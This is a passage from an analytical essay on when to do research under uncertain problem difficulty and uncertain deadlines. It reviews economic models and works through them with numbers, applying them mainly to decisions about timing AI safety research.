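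For each unfinished project, Lichtenberg divided the effort expected in the next year by the average yearly effort to date. A ratio above 1 means the firm planned to speed up. To limit the effect of outliers, he dropped ratios above 4, about a tenth of the sample. The mean of the rest was 1.30, and the median was between 1.13 and 1.18 in every category of project. This agrees with the prediction that effort tends to rise as a project nears completion.

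He then compared projects with different amounts of uncertainty. Firms forecast project length least accurately for basic research and for studies that formulate new concepts, and more accurately for applied research and for development. According to the theory, the more uncertain projects should have had flatter paths of effort, because their success hazard rates are more likely to fall. But the mean ratio was 1.30 for basic research, 1.28 for applied research and 1.30 for development, and highest for concept studies, at 1.39.

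The evidence for rising effort is weaker than the mean ratio suggests. On average, firms overestimated the effort they would use by about 14%, which Lichtenberg noted could explain about half of the mean ratio's excess over 1. With the same correction, the median ratio shows almost no increase for a typical project. Dropping the highest ratios also lowered the mean. However, the records count only labour, and spending on equipment and materials may grow faster as a project nears completion.

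The same records give some information about the hazard rate. The chance that a project would be completed in the next period first rose with its age and then fell, peaking at about a year and a half for development projects. Lichtenberg found a similar but more pronounced pattern when he measured person-years instead of time. This resembles the case in which the best level of spending may rise and later fall. But the chance of completion may have fallen only because the easier projects were completed early. Completing a project is also not quite the same as solving the problem it addressed.

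### A fixed deadline and the last-minute rush

In the models without a deadline, discounting is the only reason to vary the pace. A deadline adds another reason, because effort scheduled for later may turn out to be unnecessary.

Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studied a team that must reach an unknown level of total effort by a known date. Members cannot see how hard the others are working. Each pays for their own effort, with quadratic costs, and all receive the full prize as soon as the team succeeds. If the team has only one member, effort per year, a, changes according to

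rate of change of a = ½ · h · a² + r · a − r · h / (2c)

Here the prize is 1 and working at rate a costs c · a² per year. At the deadline, a equals h/(2c). The two terms containing r then cancel, leaving ½ · h · a². This is positive, so effort is rising just before the deadline. Külpmann calls this a *last-minute rush* and proves that it occurs for any smooth distribution of difficulty with a positive density at every level of effort, even if the success hazard rate is falling steeply.

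If the planner doesn't discount the future, only the first term remains and effort rises throughout. The equation then has a simple solution, in which the best rate of effort is proportional to

1 / √(chance that the problem is still unsolved)

A planner who knows the difficulty and doesn't discount the future would work at a constant pace. If the difficulty is unknown, the planner should move some work to the end, because an early success would make that work unnecessary.

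Suppose the deadline in the running example is known to be year 30, and the planner wants total effort to reach 1,000 researcher-years by then. If difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, the best schedule starts with about 23 researchers and ends with just under 40. Keeping the number constant at 33 would raise the expected cost by only 2%. Using the averages from the example, 10 researchers for the first decade and 45 for the next two, would raise it by about 20%. So unknown difficulty justifies some growth in a field before a known deadline, but much less than in the example. The exact pace has little effect on the cost as long as it doesn't vary too much.

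Discounting can change this path if the prize comes on completion. An impatient planner then wants the prize early, and a falling success hazard rate can make effort decline for a while before the final rush. But if a solution is useless until the deadline, as with a vaccine for an outbreak on a known date, finishing early doesn't bring the reward forward, so the last term of the equation disappears and effort rises throughout. Research against a public danger is closer to this case than to a race for a commercial prize.

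In a team, free-riding reduces effort, since each member bears the whole burden of their own work but shares the benefit with the others. Külpmann found that the team's total effort to date is never higher than would be best for its members together. With a constant success hazard rate, at the deadline each member of a five-person team works at a fifth of the best pace. A larger team still does more work in total, although each member does less.

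Members also respond to work they believe the others have already done. If the success hazard rate rises with effort, that work makes everyone more hopeful, so they do more. If the rate falls, as it does over much of the range for problems of unknown order of magnitude, past work without success discourages them and makes free-riding worse. In that case, Külpmann recommends smaller teams and suggests redefining success, for example by counting a project as successful if it rules out every reasonable approach.

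A single planner has no reason to free-ride or to fear discouraging teammates, but still rushes at the last minute, because the rush occurs both in the plan that is best for the whole team and in the one its members follow. Managers therefore can't take late effort as proof of procrastination.

The rush depends on how cost varies with effort. Külpmann points out that a similar model by Bonatti and Hörner, in which cost is proportional to effort, has no rush. The rush also requires that people can speed up at the end by putting in enough effort, which is a poor assumption for work that must go through many stages in order.

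*Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) models a firm that has a maximum rate of spending and whose estimate of the remaining cost changes at random. The firm can become more willing to invest as the deadline approaches, contrary to the usual view that an option to invest loses value as time runs out. But in the version without random changes, the firm proceeds only if it can finish in time at its maximum rate, so a project too far from completion doesn't get a final burst of effort.

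### Returning to abandoned approaches

The models so far treat all effort as interchangeable and determine only how much to use each year. Researchers also have to decide which approach to pursue.

In Wu's model, the solver has a constant supply of effort and can think of a new approach at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with the same probability, independently of the others, and the problem is either easy or hard. There is no deadline, but the solver prefers an early breakthrough to a late one.

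If the solver knows the difficulty, the best policy is to work on each approach for the same amount of time and then abandon it permanently. That time is longer if new approaches take a lot of resources to start, and shorter if valid ones tend to work quickly. The solver learns nothing about the other approaches when one fails.

Unknown difficulty links the approaches. Failure on the second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a valid approach to a hard problem can easily fail for a long time. The first approach may therefore have been sound after all. Wu showed that the best policy has a threshold of effort for each number of approaches tried, and that these thresholds rise:

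1. Work on the first approach until it has received K₁ units of effort.
2. Think of a second approach and give it K₁ units too.
3. Divide effort equally between the two until each has received K₂ units, where K₂ is larger than K₁.
4. Think of a third approach, bring it up to K₂, then work on all three until each has received K₃, and so on.

Every threshold lies between the best threshold for a problem known to be easy and the best threshold for a problem known to be hard.

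In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs come twice as fast if it is easy. The solver leaves the first approach at time 1.06, works on the second until 2.12, works on both until 2.25, and then thinks of a third. During the work on the second approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 69%. The probability that the first approach is valid also rises, from 41% to 43%, even though the solver is not working on it.

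The expected rate of breakthroughs on the first approach still falls over that period, because the problem now looks harder. The solver returns to that approach because a new one has also become less attractive and takes effort to think of. The effect is modest here, since returning to the first two approaches takes up only 6% of the time before the third one.

Wu finds that as long as a hard problem is solvable, the solver never stops thinking of new approaches, even if someone who knew the problem was hard would not have started. Long failure on a fixed set of approaches eventually suggests that all of them are flawed, and flawed approaches would have failed whether the problem was easy or hard. The probability that the problem is hard then moves back towards its starting value, at which a new approach was worth trying. If a hard problem is impossible, however, the solver stops after a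 finite number of approaches.

Wu's solver persists where the one in Grossman and Shapiro's model gives up, mainly because Wu's solver pays only for new approaches and can work on existing ones for free. His results about returning are more general, and hold for many other distributions of how quickly approaches succeed, as long as harder problems call for more time on each approach.

### Exploring alternatives before a deadline

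A deadline is another reason to return to an old idea. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) considered someone whose initial idea may be fundamentally flawed. The solver can work on that idea, which they call *doing*, or look for a better one, which they call *thinking*. Doing can produce a solution directly, but thinking produces only progress, such as a new product design, which takes more time to turn into a solution. Progress is therefore worth less the later it comes, and nothing at the deadline.

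The paper's main example is an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before the money runs out. The entrepreneur can launch the first version of a product straight away or do customer research that may lead to a better one.

If there is no deadline and the initial idea looks promising enough, the solver starts with it, loses confidence as it fails, and eventually switches permanently to exploring alternatives. If there is a deadline but effort costs nothing and both routes lead to equally good solutions, the solver explores while there is still time to use the results, then returns to the initial idea when time is short. Carnehl and Schneider call this last stretch a Hail Mary, after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. If there is a deadline and effort is costly, the best plan can be to try the initial idea, explore alternatives, and then return to the initial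 idea.

Suppose that the initial idea is sound with probability 80% and, if sound, produces a solution at a rate of 0.75 per year. Exploration finds an alternative at a rate of 1 per year, which then produces a solution at the same rate. A year of work costs a tenth of the prize. Solving the model for three deadlines gives these plans, which apply as long as neither progress nor a solution arrives:

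| Deadline | Initial idea at first | Exploration | Initial idea at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | None | None |
| 42 months | None | 25 months | 17 months |
| 72 months | 7 months | 52 months | 13 months |

Cutting the deadline from 72 months to 42 brings exploration forward from month 7 to the start. With 72 months, the solver has time to try for a quick success first and explore if that fails, but with 42 the solver needs those early months for exploration. Cutting the deadline to 12 months removes exploration altogether, because any progress from it would probably come too late to use. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that an investor who wants thorough customer research might therefore set a deadline shorter than the investor's own horizon. This doesn't work if the entrepreneur is too confident in the initial idea, which in the example means giving it more than about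 an 89% chance of being sound. Such an entrepreneur will start with the idea whatever the deadline.

They use the model to explain *false starts*, in which entrepreneurs launch a product before finding out what customers want. They prove that moving all work on the initial idea to the end would raise the chance of success by the deadline. A false start can still be the better choice, because succeeding early saves effort.

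In the 72-month example, exploring first for the same 52 months would raise the chance of success only from 98.1% to 98.4% and add about a month of expected work. A month of work costs about 0.8% of the prize, which is more than the added chance of success is worth, so the false start is worthwhile. If a year of work cost 1% of the prize instead of 10%, the same false start would be a mistake. The argument for exploring alternatives early is therefore stronger for many public dangers, where failure would be much worse than the cost of the work, than for an entrepreneur.

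Carnehl and Schneider assumed that the solver knows the deadline. They report that the same three patterns remain if the deadline arrives at random, as long as it becomes more likely to arrive as time passes.

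## What an unknown deadline does to the value of early work

Work done at any time before a known deadline counts equally, but when the deadline is unknown, postponed work may come too late. In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt argued chiefly that people should prefer earlier work, all else being equal, because the deadline is uncertain, returns diminish, and more people will probably work on the problem later. He made this argument in words and used his explicit models to compare work aimed at different scenarios. A short derivation shows how large the advantage of early work is and what it depends on.

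### The value of a unit of work at a given date

The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Other people do the same amount of work whatever this person does.
- Nobody learns anything by waiting.
- A solution has no value before the deadline.
- Work keeps its full value until the deadline.

Let f(T) be the probability density of the deadline, so that f(T) multiplied by a short interval is the chance that the deadline falls in that interval. Let X(T) be total effort by time T, and let g(X) be the marginal value of effort at that total, which is the slope of F. If the deadline falls at T, a unit of work done at any earlier time t raises the chance of success by g(X(T)). If the deadline falls before t, the unit adds nothing. Averaging over all possible deadlines gives

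value of a unit at time t = ∫ₜ^∞ f(T) · g(X(T)) dT

If the unit is postponed slightly, it no longer counts when the deadline falls during the delay. Nothing else changes, so the unit's value falls at the rate f(t) · g(X(t)), which is never negative. An early unit counts in every scenario in which a late one does, and in some others. The two are worth the same only if the deadline cannot fall between them, or if one more unit could not have made a difference by a deadline in that interval.

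Other models also weight outcomes by the probability of each deadline. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* does this for computer programs that may be interrupted at any moment. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance that it goes well if it arrives then.

Evolutionary biology has a similar result, which goes back to W. D. Hamilton. A fixed reduction in the risk of death adds more to fitness the earlier in life it comes, because surviving a danger at 20 preserves all the reproduction that surviving one at 40 would, plus any reproduction between those ages. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives this from an integral over future reproduction, which has the same structure as the integral over deadlines.

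### Solving the running example

In the running example, the early scenario has a probability of 0.2 and receives 100 researcher-years, while the late one receives 1,000. Under the log-uniform distribution, one more researcher-year adds 0.145 percentage points to the chance of success in the early scenario and 0.0145 in the late one. Its expected value is then

now: 0.2 × 0.145 + 0.8 × 0.0145 = 0.041 percentage points

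after year 10: 0.8 × 0.0145 = 0.012 percentage points

A researcher-year now is worth 3.5 times as much as one after year 10. If returns were linear, so that each researcher-year added the same amount whatever the total, it would be worth only 1.25 times as much (1/0.8).

Waiting carries the same 20% risk of being too late in both cases. The difference comes from how little work gets done in the early scenario. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year does ten times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one, so the early scenario accounts for 71% of the value of work done now, even though its probability is only 20%.

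More generally, if k is the marginal value at the early deadline divided by the marginal value at the late one, the advantage of working now is 1 + (0.2/0.8) × k:

| Returns to effort | k | Value now ÷ value after year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years certainly too few | 0 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.25 |
| Square-root | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Logarithmic, two independent parts | 5 | 2.25 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 3.5 |
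| Pareto with α = 0.5 | 32 | 8.9 |

The growth of the field matters as much as the shape of returns. If people spread the same 1,000 researcher-years evenly over 30 years, they would have done 333 by year 10, and the advantage under logarithmic returns would fall from 3.5 to 1.75. If they did all 1,000 in the first decade, the advantage would fall to 1.25.

Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, considered whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He put a 1-in-5 chance on transformative AI arriving within five years, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. If success were equally valuable in every scenario, the book would therefore keep 80% of its expected value. Ord added that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of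 being late. In the running example with logarithmic returns, work that takes effect only after year 10 keeps 29% of the value of work that takes effect at once.

In the example, there is no reason to hurry within the first decade. The deadline cannot fall before year 10, so a researcher-year in year 9 is worth the same as one today.

### How much better later work has to be

People usually wait because they expect to do better work later. Suppose that waiting makes a unit of work more effective at a rate of ρ a year, whether through better tools, a clearer view of the problem or interest on unspent money. The unit's value at time t is then e^(ρt) times the integral. This product rises with t as long as ρ is greater than f(t) · g(X(t)) divided by the integral. Dividing both by the chance that the deadline has not yet come gives a rule for waiting:

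wait only if ρ > deadline hazard rate × g(X(t)) / (average of g(X(T)) over later deadlines)

The hazard rate measures how likely the deadline is to arrive during the wait. The ratio measures how much more the unit of work would matter if the deadline arrived now than if it arrived at a typical later time. With a hazard rate of 5% a year and a ratio of 3, waiting is justified only if work becomes over 15% more effective each year.

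A ratio of 3 is easy to reach. Suppose returns are logarithmic, the hazard rate stays at 5%, and total effort grows by 10% a year. The marginal value of a unit then falls by 10% for each year that the deadline recedes, and its average over later deadlines is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or a third of its present level. The threshold is then the hazard rate plus the growth rate of total effort, or 15%. With square-root returns, it is the hazard rate plus half the growth rate, or 10%, and with linear returns it is the hazard rate alone, or 5%.

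The linear case has a long history in economics. Irving Fisher claimed that people are more impatient to consume when they are unsure how long they will live. According to *Optimal retirement consumption with a stochastic force of mortality* (2012), Menahem Yaari made this rigorous in 1965 by adding the mortality rate to the rate at which people discount the future. Tannira and Bettencourt find that many such decisions follow one rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate. In their model of a human-like life history, a proportional rise in fertility is most valuable at age 26.4, slightly before fertility peaks at 27.2, because some people die before the peak and, in a growing population, later births count for less. With diminishing returns, the rule also includes the ratio of marginal values.

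When an improvement reaches everyone, X(T) has to count other people's work at its improved effectiveness too. If better tools make all research 20% more effective each year, and the number of researchers doesn't shrink, total effort eventually grows by at least 20% a year. With logarithmic returns and a 5% hazard rate, the threshold is at least 25%, so the tools alone never justify waiting. With square-root returns, the same hazard rate and a constant number of researchers, the threshold is 15%, so the tools do justify waiting.

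The rule compares working at one moment with working slightly later, which can mislead when the risk is concentrated on a few dates. In the running example, the hazard rate is zero for the first ten years, so anyone whose work is improving at all should wait until just before year 10. Deciding whether to wait longer requires comparing that date with the best later one, just before year 30. With logarithmic returns, the later date is better if e^(20ρ) exceeds 3.5, which means an improvement of more than 6.3% a year. With linear returns, 1.1% a year is enough.

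### If the assumptions fail

Cotton-Barratt found it particularly questionable to assume that extra work has no effect on other people's work. He also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and total effort grows exponentially from what people have already done. In that model, a unit of work that raises total effort by 1% today also raises it by 1% at every later deadline. In the case with a 5% hazard rate and 10% growth, this makes a unit three times as valuable. But the threshold for waiting stays at 15%, because a postponed unit adds a smaller percentage to a larger total.

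Other people might instead do less. If a researcher-year now led others to do one less researcher-year between years 10 and 30, it would add nothing in the late scenario, but it would still be worth 2.5 times as much as a year of work after year 10 that displaced nobody. A reader of Ord's 2014 essay, published by the Global Priorities Project, made the related objection that someone who solves the easy problems early leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the gains cancel out. The gains do cancel out in the late scenario, where total effort is the same whether a unit of work comes early or late, but in the early scenario there is no later work to offset them.

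A researcher who waits may also learn that the extra work isn't needed. In the running example, there is a one-in-three chance that 100 researcher-years will have solved the problem by year 10. If a researcher who has waited can switch to something equally worthwhile whenever the problem no longer needs work, the fair comparison is value per researcher-year actually spent on the problem, and the advantage of working now falls from 3.5 to 1.9. A researcher with no other good use for the time gets no such benefit from waiting.

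Dropping the third assumption strengthens the case for early work. If a vaccine saves lives every year from its discovery, finding it sooner saves more lives even if the pandemic it was meant for doesn't come soon.

The best time to work also depends on how fast the work loses value. Cook and Corlouer guess that research on AGI safety loses about 3% of its value a year, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. At 3%, a researcher-year now in the running example is still worth 2.3 times as much as one just before year 30. At 20%, a researcher-year now is worth only a third as much as one just before year 30, but one just before year 10 is worth 2.5 times as much. Fast decay therefore favours working shortly before a likely deadline, which may be an early one. If the hazard rate is constant and total effort grows steadily, decay gives no reason to wait, because a deadline that hasn't arrived by the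 end of the wait is still as far away on average as it was at the start.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines decay and improvement together. In its model, a leading AI company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The company can pause for a year at any point to do safety research, and what it learns reduces the danger at every later stage. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

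| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best time to start the pause | Fall in risk if started at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

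A long wait helps only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. The inputs are a forecasting group's judgments, not measurements. Unlike the running example, the model also includes a reason to pause early, which is that a pause is more dangerous when the company already has a more capable system.

All these calculations assume that the research does not affect the deadline. The integral therefore overstates the value of research that brings the deadline forward and understates the value of research that delays it. Cook and Corlouer make the same assumption and expect it to matter little if AGI arrives soon, because people could then do little to delay it.

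### Constant and rising hazard rates

If the deadline's hazard rate is constant, and improvement and growth in total effort are steady, the comparison between working and waiting is the same every year. Someone who has reason to wait this year will have the same reason next year, and will keep waiting until the deadline arrives. In practice, improvement must eventually slow down, and the timing of that slowdown determines when to start.

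Suppose a researcher's skill grows by 20% a year for ten years and then stops growing, while total effort grows by 10% a year and the hazard rate is 5%. With logarithmic returns, the researcher should train for all ten years. This raises the expected value of a year of work by 65%, even though there is a 39% chance that the deadline will arrive before the training ends.

A hazard rate that will rise makes waiting cheaper beforehand and more expensive afterwards. The low ends of the survey on quantum computers implied about 3% a year for ten years and then about 7%. If the rate stayed at 7% from then on, and total effort grew by 10% a year with logarithmic returns, the threshold for waiting would change as follows:

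| Time | Threshold if the hazard stays at 3% | Threshold if it rises to 7% in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 13% | 10.7% |
| Just before year 10 | 13% | 7.3% |
| After year 10 | 13% | 17% |

Someone whose own work is improving by 12% a year should start now if the hazard (the yearly chance that the deadline arrives) will stay at 3%, but should wait ten years if it will rise. An expected rise lowers the rate of improvement needed to justify waiting, because the deadline is more likely to fall after the wait and will probably come sooner once the wait ends, before total effort has grown as much.

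Tannira and Bettencourt analyze a similar problem, choosing when to retire. Earnings grow more slowly with age while the risk of death rises, and the two rates meet between 62 and 67, depending on education. To get these realistic ages, they had to set mortality below its actual level, using about 0.7% a year at age 65 instead of the 1% to 1.6% in life tables.

A planner's estimate of the hazard rate can also fall. If the true rate is constant but unknown, each year without the event is evidence that it is low. Under one distribution that Tannira and Bettencourt use, an expected rate of 5% a year drops to 2.5% after 20 such years.

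Ord's forecast for transformative AI implies a hazard rate that rises and then falls. He gives a 10% chance within three years, about 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. The hazard rate is therefore about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6% for the next two, 7% from then until 2038, and under 2% on average afterwards. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave the same median and said that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. Under such a forecast, postponing work does the most harm in the next decade or so, and researchers can be more patient if the deadline hasn't arrived by the 2040s.

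### Advance warning

*Advance warning* is information that the deadline is close. It lets people hold effort in reserve and still use it if the deadline comes early.

How much this helps depends on how likely a warning is and how much of the reserve people can still use after it. Let s be the probability of a warning times the fraction of the reserve that is still usable. Multiplying the threshold for waiting by (1 − s) allows for warnings, since only the unusable part of the reserve is at risk. If warnings come half the time and leave time to use the whole reserve, a 15% threshold falls to 7.5%. If they always come but leave time to use only a tenth of it, the threshold falls to 13.5%. In the running example, the advantage of working now would fall from 3.5 to about 1.6 in the first case and to 2.8 in the second.

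Cook and Corlouer estimated these quantities for AGI. They guessed that a warning, if there was one, would come half a year ahead, with a 90% interval of one month to two years. They expected that funders could spend about 10% of their money in that time, because some assets would be hard to sell quickly and funders might doubt that the warning was real. They also thought that doubling spending at that point would speed up progress by only about 3.5%.

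A signal can also come too late for any new work but in time for people to use what they already have. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a machine that reads postcodes and must send off each letter when a signal announces the next one. If the time available were known in advance, the machine should run the single most accurate procedure that fits. Because the time is unknown, it should run a quick, rough procedure first and then slower, more accurate ones. At the best average speed in the simulation, this sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure. A research team that may get only a last-minute signal has a similar reason to produce a usable rough solution before trying for a better one.

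Responding to a false alarm does less harm than missing a real one. Someone who responds to a false alarm does the work earlier than planned and loses the improvement that waiting would have brought, but the work still counts at the real deadline if it lasts until then.

Whether people should rely on a warning is disputed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist argued that people should wait to work on most problems until the problems appear in a substantial form, partly because saving resources leaves more to work with later. He also expected concrete signs of problems with AI before it was too late to act, according to a summary of the interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

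Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Some dangers are much easier to predict. Engineers could have waited for better measurements of the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4 and still had years to prepare.

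## Comparing work for early deadlines with work for late ones

So far, we have assumed that a unit of work helps with every later deadline, but a lot of work helps with only some of them. According to EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, if climate change does great harm within the next decade, the cause will probably be unforeseen feedback effects rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions. A plan for coping with a sudden feedback may do little about gradual warming, and a new low-carbon industry would come too late to stop a feedback that starts in five years.

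Suppose that a researcher in the running example can aim a year of work at either scenario, and that the work is useless in the other one. The early scenario still receives 100 researcher-years of useful work and the late one 1,000. With logarithmic returns, the expected value of the extra year is

aimed at the early scenario: 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029 percentage points

aimed at the late scenario: 0.8 × 0.0145 = 0.012 percentage points

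The work aimed at the early scenario is worth 2.5 times as much, even though the late scenario is four times as likely.

### The argument for early scenarios

Cotton-Barratt reached this kind of conclusion in his 2015 paper by the following steps:

1. People who are very unsure how difficult a problem is spread their beliefs over several orders of magnitude, so they should expect diminishing returns.
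2. They are also unsure when they will need the solution.
3. If they need it early, they have less time, so they will do less work on it in total.
4. An extra unit of work therefore raises the chance of success more if the deadline is early than if it is late.
5. People should therefore give early scenarios more weight than the probability and the stakes alone would justify.

The conclusion is only that early scenarios should get extra weight, which may not be enough to make up for a low probability. In the running example, work aimed at the early scenario is the better choice only if that scenario has more than about a 9% chance.

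Step 3 always holds for work that counts in both scenarios, because total effort never falls as time passes. It may not hold for specialized work. If everyone prepared for the early scenario and then lost interest when the deadline didn't arrive, the late scenario could end up with less work than the early one.

### The direct-value model

To compare the two kinds of work, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three quantities:

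value of a unit of work = probability of the scenario × relevance ÷ total effort the scenario will receive

The division by total effort comes from logarithmic returns, under which the marginal value of effort is proportional to 1/effort. Relevance is the share of a unit's full value that survives if people do the work now and not just before the deadline. Dividing the value for the early scenario by the value for the late one gives

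early ÷ late = (ratio of probabilities, early to late) × (ratio of relevance, early to late) × (ratio of total effort, late to early)

Total effort here is also adjusted for relevance. If all the work on a scenario were half as relevant, the relevance of the extra unit would halve, but so would the total effort, leaving more of the problem unsolved. The extra unit would therefore be worth as much as before. Relevance affects the result only if work done now is less relevant than the other work on the same scenario.

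The full model also allows for different beliefs about how difficult the two problems are. Cotton-Barratt left this out of the simple version because it rarely matters much. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would change by a factor of two. The model assumes that success is equally valuable in both scenarios, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes for AI.

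### Estimates from 2015

Cotton-Barratt applied the model to research on making AI safe. In his early scenario, roughly human-level AGI would arrive within 20 years, by 2035. In his late scenario, it would arrive in the 50 years after that. He left out later arrival dates because he thought work done in 2015 would matter less in those cases.

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford where he worked. They discussed the probabilities before giving their estimates, but did not discuss the other quantities.

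| Ratio | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, early to late | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort, late to early | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The direct-value model uses the first three rows. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one aimed at the late scenario. The probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AGI arrived by 2085, there was an 18% chance of it arriving by 2035.

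The answer could have been anywhere from 0.12, using the lowest estimates of all three ratios, to 153, using the highest, though no single researcher necessarily held either set of views. If the probability ratio stays at its median, 19 of the 25 combinations of the five relevance estimates and the five total effort estimates favour the early scenario. Five of the six exceptions use the lowest estimate of total effort, in which the late scenario receives only 1.4 times as much work as the early one. With median values for the other two ratios, the early scenario comes out ahead only if the late one receives at least three times as much work, so the estimate of total effort is the one most worth checking.

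These were guesses about AI that a few colleagues made in 2015, and nearly 12 of the 20 years in the early window have now passed. Calling a 20-year window "soon" was normal at the time. Helen Toner, quoted in *Broad timelines*, recalls that before ChatGPT people used "short timelines" to mean something like 10 to 20 years. More recent figures use much narrower windows. For example, a 2026 post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, triples the value of work for deadlines before 2029 and divides it by three for deadlines after 2036.

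### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that extra work has no effect on how much other people do. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, work attracts more work, so a unit that raises the total by 1% today still raises it by 1% when the deadline comes. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% rise adds the same chance of success whatever the total, so the deadline stops mattering and the comparison becomes

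early ÷ late = (ratio of probabilities, early to late) × (ratio of effort so far, late to early)

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the late scenario by about 1.5 to 1. For example, suppose the early scenario has had 100 researcher-years of work and the late one 300. One more year raises the early total by 1% and the late total by a third of 1%, but the late scenario is about 4.5 times as likely. The extreme estimates give products from 0.17 to 17.

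This formula leaves out relevance, which makes sense if the benefit comes mainly through the people the work attracts, because they can choose their own projects later. If the median relevance ratio of 1.5 applied too, the answer would be 0.99, which is nearly a tie.

Cotton-Barratt thought the growth model was probably too favourable to the late scenario, since it lets a field grow exponentially right up to the deadline. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. His main conclusion was that neither kind of work was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, so an unusually good project for one scenario would often be better than a typical project for the other. He also concluded that work on the late scenario was useful mainly for attracting more work, and that people should plan it accordingly.

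### Returns and uncertain totals

Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of both models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In the direct-value model, linear returns would remove the factor of 10 for total effort, making work for the late scenario worth three times as much as work for the early one. Square-root returns would reduce that factor to 3.2 and make the two almost equal. S-shaped returns could make work for the early scenario nearly worthless if the total effort by the early deadline is too small to achieve much.

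Nobody knows how much work each scenario will receive, so with logarithmic returns the formula needs the average of 1/effort, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average effort. Suppose the early scenario will certainly receive 100 researcher-years, while the late one will receive either 100 or 1,900 with equal probability. Using the late scenario's average effort of 1,000 would give a ratio of 10. But the average of 1/100 and 1/1,900 is about 1/190, so the correct ratio is 1.9. With the other medians unchanged, this lowers the result from 3.3 to 0.63, which favors work for the late scenario.

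The correction is large because extra work does the most good when little other work is being done. Work on the late scenario is valuable partly because everyone else might neglect it. A 10% chance that the late scenario receives only 10 researcher-years adds as much to the average of 1/effort as a guaranteed total of 100 would. Uncertainty about the early total raises the value of early-scenario work in the same way, but a total 30 years away is usually harder to predict than one 10 years away. So the correction will tend to favour the late scenario, and comparisons that use only the most likely totals will tend to overstate the case for the early one.

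Averaging the final ratio causes a separate problem. Suppose someone thinks early-scenario work is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as late-scenario work or a tenth as much. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so early-scenario work looks more valuable. But the ratio of late to early is also either 0.1 or 10, so its average is 5.05 too, and late-scenario work looks more valuable under the same beliefs. Cotton-Barratt advised working out the expected value of each kind of work separately and only then dividing one by the other.

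### Leaving the harder parts to others

In the comments on Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, one reader imagined that the risks from AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and that most safety research would happen after year 20. The reader argued for starting soon, because someone who did so would do a larger share of the total research if the risks arrived in 10 years. Another reader objected that this only leaves the harder parts to everyone else.

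The reply is right that it's a common mistake to value an extra year of work by how much the field has done so far. When a field has done only 10 researcher-years of work, one more year seems to add 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success, because the easy parts are still unsolved. But if the total will reach 100 by the deadline, someone else would have solved most of those parts anyway, and the extra year adds only 0.14 points. If the total will reach 1,000, it adds 0.014. The value of the extra year depends on the total at the deadline, not on whether that year comes first or last. The direct-value model already uses that total, so the objection doesn't undermine it.

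The second reader allowed an exception for fields where the amount of work depends on how much people have already done, which is the growth model's assumption. In such a field, solving the easy parts early moves the whole field forward. The reader doubted that AI safety was such a field but thought that cultured meat might be.

People may also respond to extra work by doing less themselves, because fewer good opportunities remain. In an essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt guessed that extra resources have little effect on other people's contributions in the very short term, may or may not attract more in the medium term, and may displace some in the long term. If so, displacement would mostly affect late-scenario work. If each unit of late-scenario work eventually led others to do half a unit less, its value would halve, and the advantage of early-scenario work would rise from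 3.3 to 6.6.

### Work that carries over

Few projects are completely useless in one of the scenarios. Let s be the value of early-scenario work if the deadline turns out to be late, as a fraction of what late-scenario work would be worth then. Let u be the corresponding fraction for late-scenario work if the deadline turns out to be early. With the 2015 medians, the ratio becomes

early ÷ late = (3.3 + s) / (1 + 3.3u)

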